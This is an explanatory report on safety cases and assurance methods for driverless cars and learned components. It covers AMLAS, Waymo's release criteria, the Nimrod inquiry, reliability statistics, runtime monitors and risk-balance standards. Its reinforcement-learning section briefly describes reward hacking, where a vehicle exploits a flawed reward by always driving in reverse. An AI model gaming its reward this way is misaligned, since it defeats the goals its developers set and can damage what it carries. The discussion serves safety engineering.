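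The detector must also keep this score as conditions vary. The team lists six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. In stage 3, the team needs images of every combination that can occur. The example images come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also has too few images of heavy rain, so it generates artificial ones. Both changes are sensible, but the second requires support for the added claim that the detector responds to artificial rain as it would to real rain.

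The team selects a model in stage 4 and tests it in stage 5 on data that the developers have not seen. These data are chosen to include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the model's failure rate on them is not its failure rate in the ODD. In stage 6, engineers compress the model to fit the car's computer. Compression can make the model less accurate, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer.

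AMLAS assumes that the wider safety analysis has found the right requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe a medical application in which this assumption failed. After a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis went into use, its users discovered that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on its map. The original analysis had missed this hazard, so the team had to return to stage 1. Better test results for the classifier would not have exposed the problem, because the classification was correct.

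Borg and colleagues believe their work on SMIRK was the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. Even for one detector on an almost empty road, they needed 34 documents and other items of evidence. They learned that simulated images gave them poor examples of non-pedestrians, and that the team needed training to interpret detection scores. Their third lesson concerns the formula they used to choose the best of several candidate models. The formula set the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms, so choosing it was a decision about safety, even though it looked technical. When a safety case is published, outsiders can at least find such a choice and object to it.

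### Components that learn by trial and error or take instructions

The original AMLAS stages are designed for models trained on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the software instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. In stage 3, the team replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which the developers do not see. In stage 4, the team also records the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward, because software can exploit flaws in it. For instance, a delivery vehicle might earn a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could damage its load.

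Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones.

| Test | Missions | Reached destination | Hit obstacle | Average steps in danger zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 7.6% | 15.9 |
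| Verification, random start | 500 | 60.8% | 5.4% | 15.5 |
| Verification, start near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 7.6% | 23.5 |

They conclude that the vehicle passed the general tests but failed the targeted one, and they send it back to stage 3. The separate verification plan revealed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. But some of the evidence doesn't support the claims. With 1,000 missions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a result of 60.2% does not show that the true rate is at least 60%. A result of 57.6% in 250 missions does not show that the true rate is below 60% either. An average of 16 steps in danger zones does not show that no mission exceeds 20.

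As printed, one of the formulas for the mathematical check requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions, because the codes for collision and arrival are swapped. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint. Still, specialists in safety arguments made these slips in a short example, which suggests that an argument can have a complete structure and still contain unsound reasoning.

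Driving models that combine vision, language and action (VLA) raise a different problem, because a passenger can give the car dangerous instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate method called RAISE. The paper's hazard analysis covers nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and identifies what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. It also includes "safe events", which are instructions the car should obey, with their expected outcomes. RAISE then provides two templates for arguing that the car rejects the dangerous instructions and accepts the safe ones. An instruction to reverse may be harmless in an empty car park but fatal if a child is behind the car, so each claim has to specify the situation.

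Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a driving model that they consider only in the CARLA simulator. One reason they give for the goal of accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect penalty points, so the safety goal is based partly on a benchmark's scoring rule. They call RAISE an initial approach and have yet to add ambiguous or hostile instructions. RAISE gives developers a list of questions about a car driven by such a model, but it is not evidence that SimLingo is safe.

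*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of generative models often discover what a model can do only after training it. If a company builds its product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change that model without notice, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

### How Waymo decides on a release

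Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company uses such an argument to release driverless cars. The argument's top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that no remaining risk would be unacceptable to society. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company applies to each release. These criteria form the main branches of Waymo's safety case, in which the company must also argue that each criterion is reasonable and that staff apply it as described.

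| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, each against a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that others start, compared with the model of an attentive driver |
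| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with a human baseline |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to recover |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | All results that involve pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, taken together |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
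| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Missing or weak requirements, and whether staff resolve serious ones on time |
| Field safety | Problems in service, with the power to suspend all or part of it |

The list includes the kinds of evidence that other camps rely on, and several criteria can catch problems that another would miss. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure might have few predicted crashes but would do badly on impeded progress. A low average crash rate could hide a fault that harms cyclists, but the review of vulnerable road users should reveal it.

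At Waymo, an expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new release, a committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit the conditions, cities, total mileage and speed of the rollout, so it may approve a release for a small fleet before a large one. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats the analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

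The board has to combine the twelve results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that adding up such different risks into one number is "not currently achievable". No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release. Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

The main shortcoming for outsiders is that Waymo publishes its criteria but not the complete set of targets, so they can't tell which results would lead the board to refuse a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and state that the criteria are "not intended to be sufficient" without the company's other processes. Another developer could therefore adopt all twelve criteria, set easy targets and approve a much more dangerous car.

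### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

Critics of safety cases usually begin with the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe inside the aircraft. BAE Systems had failed to identify this danger properly in the safety case it drew up for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

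Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the defence ministry's independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading the reports.

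The aircraft had been in service for decades when work on its safety case began, so the people writing it were justifying a decision that others had already made. A driverless-car company that has announced a launch date is under similar pressure. Its engineers may start from the conclusion that the car is ready and look for an argument to support it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the safety argument format encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Conventional hazard analysis already does this in part, but a team can still stop searching once it has enough material for a convincing document.

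A safety case can also look complete while leaving out the most important doubt. In the pedestrian detector example, a reader can check nine claims, find good evidence for each, and still not learn from the table that the car loses track of a pedestrian whenever it changes her label, as Uber's did in Tempe. The argument relies on claim 2, that analysts have found all the ways the car could strike someone, and no test can prove that claim.

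Even when a safety argument lists every doubt, nobody knows how to combine them. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of each of the nine claims, and the top claim needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all nine claims are true is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If the doubts all have the same cause, it is 95%, and if no two claims can be false at once, it is 55%. The expert's figures are compatible with any value from 55% to 95%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise call the calculation "very much a research topic".

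### Recorded doubts and independent reviewers

Supporters answer these objections by making the search for doubts part of the method. They call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector never finds a person in a wheelchair. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if half of the test images turn out to come from the training drives, the detector may still be good, but the test result no longer supports that claim.

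The authors write each defeater into the safety case beside the claim it threatens. For the wheelchair, they could proceed as follows:

1. They record the doubt that the test images contain too few wheelchair users.
2. They count them and find three among 1,000 pedestrians.
3. They collect several hundred separate encounters with wheelchair users and test the detector on these.
4. If it passes, they add the result as evidence. If it fails, they retrain it or narrow the claim, and the defeater stays open until a new test succeeds.

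A reviewer can then see which doubts the authors considered and how they dealt with them. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim, which is close to what Leveson recommends. Recording defeaters does not solve the problem of adding up confidence. The authors usually work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters, and they may be too lenient.

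The record also contains only the doubts that somebody raised, so it helps to involve people with no stake in the answer. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the methods it describes, though both groups work for the company. Favarò and colleagues give confirmation bias as one reason for the separation.

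Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme over several months. According to the trade site EVMagz, the auditors found that the programme complied with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a proper process, but weaker evidence that its conclusions are right, because a company can organise its claims and evidence correctly and still set a target too low.

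The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. The adviser has to read the evidence, understand it well enough to find mistakes, and be free to say no.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is very little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most publications explained how to write a safety case or offered opinions, and that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work. For trained components, the evidence has not improved much since. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for AMLAS, based on projects in health care, cars and aerospace. Those projects show that teams can complete its six stages, but none compares accidents with and without AMLAS.

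The best-known historical example is offshore oil. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. No British platform has had an accident of that size since, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence that safety cases work. By the rule of three, 33 years without one rules out only a rate above about one every 11 years. The government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, so nobody can attribute an improvement to safety cases alone.

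Waymo's low crash rates are open to the same objection. Besides its safety cases, the company has good sensors, long experience and extensive tests, and no similar fleet has operated without a safety case for comparison. The Nimrod inquiry is evidence that a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents that were easier to understand.

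Regulators included a safety case requirement for automated driving in the UN rules of June 2026, before there was better evidence of a safety case's value. Researchers could test part of that value without waiting for accidents. They could plant known flaws in a safety case, then give the full case to one group of reviewers and the same evidence without the argument to another group. They would compare how many flaws each group finds.

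## The view that design and runtime limits must carry the case

A safety case for a driverless car may depend on a claim that no feasible test can settle, such as that a second sensor will detect the people the first one misses. Engineers in aviation and functional safety have faced this problem for decades, because the failure rates they can tolerate are too low to measure before use. They base their confidence on how a system is built, and they limit the harm its least trustworthy part can do. Under this approach, a driverless car's AI component is allowed to make mistakes as long as simpler parts around it keep the car from hurting anyone.

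### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's best-known requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flown for 30 years, a critical system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

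They then calculated how long software would have to run without a failure to justify that level of confidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. To show an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, testers would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

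Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would show that it had not.

A developer's good record adds little either. If a method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, so the next product has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

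Some later writers read the paper as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree, saying the limit depends on the system and the evidence. For example, cheap computers now allow far longer simulated tests, although the simulator's accuracy then matters more.

The requirement for cars is also less extreme. At 25 mph, the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, a rate roughly 270 times as high as the aviation limit. A car developer with a large fleet can eventually test a claim at that level, but before release it is in much the same position as an aircraft manufacturer.

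### Why backups fail together

Engineers make reliable hardware from unreliable parts by installing several and taking a vote among their outputs. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether this also works for software.

Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in a million runs. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the probability is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one system failure every 93 million hours. If the versions tend to fail together, the system could fail as often as once every 100 hours.

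Assuming independence can therefore change the result by a factor of about a million, and testing cannot confirm that assumption. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures.

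Experiments on less reliable programs have found that separately written versions fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs. Each version failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 1% of street scenes are hard, and two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 10% of those and in no others. Each then misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent across all scenes, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million scenes. They actually do so once in 10,000, even if neither detector's result in a given hard scene affects the other's.

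Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement to a level that tests can verify or give up showing by experiment that a system meets it. Aviation took the second option, keeping the requirement and relying on a strict development process.

### What prior confidence is worth

Confidence in a design can reduce the number of test miles needed, but a developer who simply assumes a convenient level of confidence can prove almost anything. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use such confidence with less risk of self-deception. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars as follows:

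1. The assessor states only what the evidence from design and verification supports. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the US average.
2. The method considers every probability distribution consistent with that statement.
3. It then uses the distribution that gives the least confidence in the final claim, here that the car is at least as safe as the average human driver.

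If nobody has died so far, the least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest bad car to detect, because a much worse one would probably have killed someone sooner. Their formula then simplifies to:

odds after driving = odds before driving × e^((p − ε)n)

Here p is the human death rate per mile, ε is the target rate and n is the number of miles without a death. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the assessor wants 95%, or 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car that meets the target has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, while one at the human rate has a 47% chance. The ratio of these chances is about 2.1, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives about 19 to 1.

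Without a prior, the rule of three requires 275 million miles. The table's results for 10% and 90% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before driving that the car meets the target | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is already 95% confident that a system meets its target needs no road test, so an unjustified prior can replace the evidence completely. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a record of eight similar systems that all met their target would justify 90% confidence. But the records of driverless fleets cannot supply the prior, because a single fleet would need about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, and Waymo's 271.3 million driverless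 miles are about 1% of that.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods and look up how often similar verified systems later had faults. This is reasonable for the subsystem's software, but it provides little evidence about whether the subsystem detects every danger.

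A strong prior also makes the first death more damaging. With 90% prior confidence and one death, the formula requires about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million without a prior. The assessor said only that the car probably meets the target, so the least favourable assumption is that a car that meets it is almost perfect. A death is then strong evidence that this car does not meet the target. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than the original target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

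### Rules for developing the software

In conventional aviation software, engineers trace every function to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. They don't have to estimate how often the software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard's explanation that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

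A trained network has no line of code for each requirement, so aviation needs a different assurance process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed one called learning assurance, as Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported. It covers much the same work as AMLAS, from requirements and data to repeating the verification on the computer that will run the network in flight. The developer also has to test whether small changes in the input change the network's output, and to estimate a bound on how much worse the network could perform on new data. Theoretical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful, so developers still depend heavily on tests. EASA later managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways of meeting the requirements, which suggests that working out how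 to comply was harder than setting them.

The standard meant to settle such details is still unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed in 2019 and is drafting it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee invited public comments on a draft in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in an annual report issued that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

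EASA proposed its first rules for AI in November 2025. It is now working towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

For road vehicles, three standards divide the work, as Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain:

- **ISO 26262** covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the situation arises and by whether someone could still control the car. The combined rating determines how strict development and checking must be.
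- **ISO 21448** (SOTIF) covers hazards without a malfunction.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts and extends both for AI components.

Without a driver to control the car, most hazards receive a stricter rating under ISO 26262 than they would in a car with one.

Good practice makes faults less likely, but nobody knows by how much, so following such a standard does not establish a failure rate. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and that hardly anyone recorded how often a property engineers "proved" turned out to be false.

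### A simple check on a complicated driver

Developers can also accept that the AI component will sometimes be wrong and build the car so that its mistakes do less harm. A runtime monitor is a separate function that watches the AI component in operation and triggers a safer action when a limit is passed. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement called Doer/Checker/Fallback:

1. The doer, which contains the AI components, proposes a path and a speed.
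2. The checker compares the proposal with fixed limits.
3. If the proposal is within the limits, the car carries it out.
4. If not, a simple fallback controller takes over and, for example, brakes to a stop.

A basic checker might calculate whether the car can stop before the nearest object in its path. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 10 + 20²/(2 × 6), or about 43 metres, to stop. If the lidar detects anything closer than that, the checker triggers the brakes without needing to classify the object as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a parcel.

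The changing labels in Uber's car in Tempe would not have affected such a checker, but it would probably still have acted too late. The pedestrian was only partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 30 metres away. Braking then could have reduced the speed of the impact but not prevented it. To react earlier, the checker would have to predict where people will walk, which would make it more complicated, or brake for everyone near the lane.

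Splitting the task this way can make testing feasible. If the doer proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000, a dangerous action gets through once in a million hours. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal, and the second with about 3,000 dangerous proposals that the checker catches. Testing the whole car would take about three million hours without a failure. But the multiplication is again valid only if the two fail independently.

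Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a partial way around this assumption. If the checker is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, the rate of joint failures is at most the doer's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the checker has any fault. A faultless checker works even in hard situations, so differences in difficulty don't matter. With a 1% chance of a fault in the checker, the limit in the example is one joint failure in 100,000 hours, a weaker but better-founded result. The argument works for code that compares two distances, as long as the distances are right, but not for a second neural network, which nobody expects to be faultless.

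Developers also have to measure how well the monitor works, and its overall accuracy can mislead them. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, so it is right 99.992% of the time. If only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed a tenth of the dangers. Salako and Muhammad also show that when a log doesn't record what kind of failure occurred, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims. It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

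### Recognising unfamiliar input

Some monitors check the AI component's inputs instead of its outputs, as SMIRK does when it rejects out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the training data covers poorly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it. A check of location and weather might catch the first case but would miss the second.

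A detector of this kind typically gives each image a score for how unusual it looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms. The table shows this tradeoff for an invented detector whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar images form two bell curves. Their averages are four standard deviations apart, which is a good separation. The camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour.

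| Unfamiliar images caught | Familiar images wrongly flagged | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.93% | 333 |
| 82% | 0.1% | 36 |
| 61% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 23% | 0.0001% | 0.036 (one every 28 hours) |

In this car, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar images would raise a false alarm every 11 seconds, even though it might look excellent on a benchmark. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many isolated false alarms, but it would help less when an odd-looking but harmless scene sets off the alarm in every frame.

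The right threshold also depends on what the car does after an alarm. In SMIRK, a rejected image means no braking, so a false alarm can cause the car to hit someone. A driverless car would instead need to drive more cautiously after an alarm.

These detectors also have a weakness that a better threshold cannot fix. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar object, in which case the detector cannot flag it.

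### What a mathematical proof covers

For small networks, engineers can sometimes replace tests with proof. The best-known example is a set of 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers trained the networks to reproduce a very large table of advice in much less memory. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or indicates that no turn is needed.

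In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each of a network's 300 internal units passes on a positive value or outputs zero, and both cases are linear. Checking every combination of cases could require up to 2³⁰⁰ checks. Reluplex instead treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It either finds an input that violates the stated requirement or proves that none exists.

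One requirement covered a fast aircraft straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks it applied to would ever output that no turn was needed in this situation. The proof covers every combination of values in the stated ranges, which no number of tests could do. For a different requirement, the program found an input on which one network gave the wrong advice.

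The proof rules out one piece of bad advice, but it does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The network could still recommend a turn in the wrong direction unless another proof excludes that. The proof also assumes that the five numbers are correct. If the other aircraft is 1,600 feet away and the tracking system reports 16,000, the network receives an input that the proof does not cover. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that proofs about conventional software have the same limit, because they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

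A pedestrian detector is much harder to verify this way, because nobody can write its requirements in terms of pixels. According to the National Academies, existing methods can prove that certain small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but they do not work for large networks. They also don't show that the original answer was right. Proof is therefore more useful for the checker and the fallback controller than for the detector.

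### Shared blind spots and unsafe stops

Critics object that a monitor often fails in the same situations as the component it watches. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated parking system whose emergency brake acts when a neural network detects an obstacle nearby. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brake does not act. The paper proposes using conditions such as fog, light and speed to estimate how far the network can be trusted. This could make the car more careful in fog, but it would not reveal a pedestrian whom the network misses on a clear day.

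Supporters reply that a monitor should use a different sensor and a simpler method, such as a lidar that measures distances without identifying objects. That removes some shared failures, including confusion over what an object is, but a parked van can still hide a person from both sensors.

Another objection is that no action is always safe for a car on an open road. Stopping is usually safe for a slow shuttle on a private site, but a car that stops on a public road may block a level crossing or get hit from behind. Engineers acknowledge this by using the term "minimal risk condition" instead of "safe state".

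Moving out of traffic can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck. The car stopped, but its software misidentified the type of collision and, because of that error, tried to pull over as a fallback, dragging her about 20 feet.

The best reply is that developers can choose conditions in which the fallback works. With the same delay and braking as before, a car travelling at 12 mph stops in about 5 metres instead of 43, so it needs a much shorter detection range. Developers can also avoid fast roads and level crossings until there is better evidence. The National Academies add that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres away can slow down and approach instead of stopping, which may allow it to identify the object.

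Whether the fallback makes the car safer can depend on how often it acts. Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 injures someone. A car that makes one emergency stop every 1,000 hours would then injure someone this way once in a million hours, about 1% of Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. If the car stopped for each of the 3.6 false alarms an hour in the table, it would injure someone about every 280 hours, nearly 40 times the baseline.

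## Whether a better average can offset a repeated failure

One way to judge a fallback is to compare the injuries that emergency stops cause with those they prevent. Positive risk balance applies the same comparison to a whole fleet, which must cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Absence of unreasonable risk, the standard in Waymo's safety case, also covers each risk separately, so a fleet with a good total can still fail because of one unacceptable risk. Scanlon and colleagues note that the relationship between the two standards is unclear.

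A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still repeat the same dangerous mistake. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet in autumn 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

### The argument from lives saved

A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Supporters of this standard usually argue from numbers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. Suppose automated cars could take over a quarter of the driving, with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Deaths in that quarter would fall from 10,000 a year to 8,000. If a regulator kept the cars off the road for five years while developers removed the remaining faults, 10,000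 more people would die.

Supporters think regulators should give those 10,000 people, whom nobody can name, the same weight as a failure anyone can watch on video, such as a car passing a school bus. They add that a developer can fix a fault in every car within weeks, while nobody can correct a bad habit shared by millions of drivers that quickly. The argument assumes that the cars are 20% safer and that they replace human driving instead of adding trips.

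### Who bears the remaining risk

Some of the 8,000 people who die in this example would have survived with human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have killed 8,500 people in cars and 1,500 pedestrians, while automated cars kill 6,000 people in cars and 2,000 pedestrians. The total is 20% lower, but a third more pedestrians die, and they never chose to ride in an automated car. The German commission wrote that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them, although it was discussing crashes that a car can no longer avoid.

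Waymo's figures show no such shift of risk onto pedestrians as a group. The company claimed 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). That figure is an average over all pedestrians, so it is weak evidence about the risk to children getting off a bus.

Another objection is that drivers have duties to particular people. Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A person who passes a stopped school bus can be fined even after 20 years without a crash. US vehicle law also deals with defects one at a time. It defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk, so the regulator NHTSA can seek a recall without showing that a fleet is worse than human drivers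 overall.

Both objections are stronger when a failure repeats. If one human driver passes a bus because he is looking at his phone, the next driver may well stop, but a software fault is in every car that runs the same version. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that 100% of its 3,067 recalled systems had the school-bus defect. The same group, children at bus stops, therefore bears the risk repeatedly.

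### The careful and competent driver

British law includes both standards in some form. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The second, a positive risk balance, is that the roads of Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

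The phrase "careful and competent" comes from criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about, so a speed that is fine on an empty street at midnight can be careless beside a school at half past eight in the morning.

The Act became law in May 2024, but it does not by itself authorise any vehicle. Ministers must first adopt the principles and set up the authorisation scheme, and in June 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full scheme. Until then, the people writing the rules must follow the standard, but no car has to pass it as a test.

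A careful driver is a harder standard to meet than an average one. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted people drive 10% of all miles and have half of all crashes. Everyone else has the other half over 90% of the miles, so their crash rate per mile is 56% of the average. A fleet with a crash rate 30% below average would have a positive risk balance but would still crash more often per mile than careful drivers.

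The real figure is difficult to estimate. Scanlon and colleagues discuss Noah Goodall's proposal to use recordings of everyday driving without risky behaviour. They object that people change their behaviour in other ways. In one study, drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be distracted by something else, so removing phones would prevent fewer crashes than expected.

A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than average would probably meet the British standard if regulators treat it as a crash rate. If they apply it to each manoeuvre, a car that drives past a stopped school bus fails to meet it, whatever the car's record. The Act also requires automated vehicles to travel legally, defined as with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. This allows some violations, but the Act sets no numerical limit.

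### Nineteen buses in Austin and six in Atlanta

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car that approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

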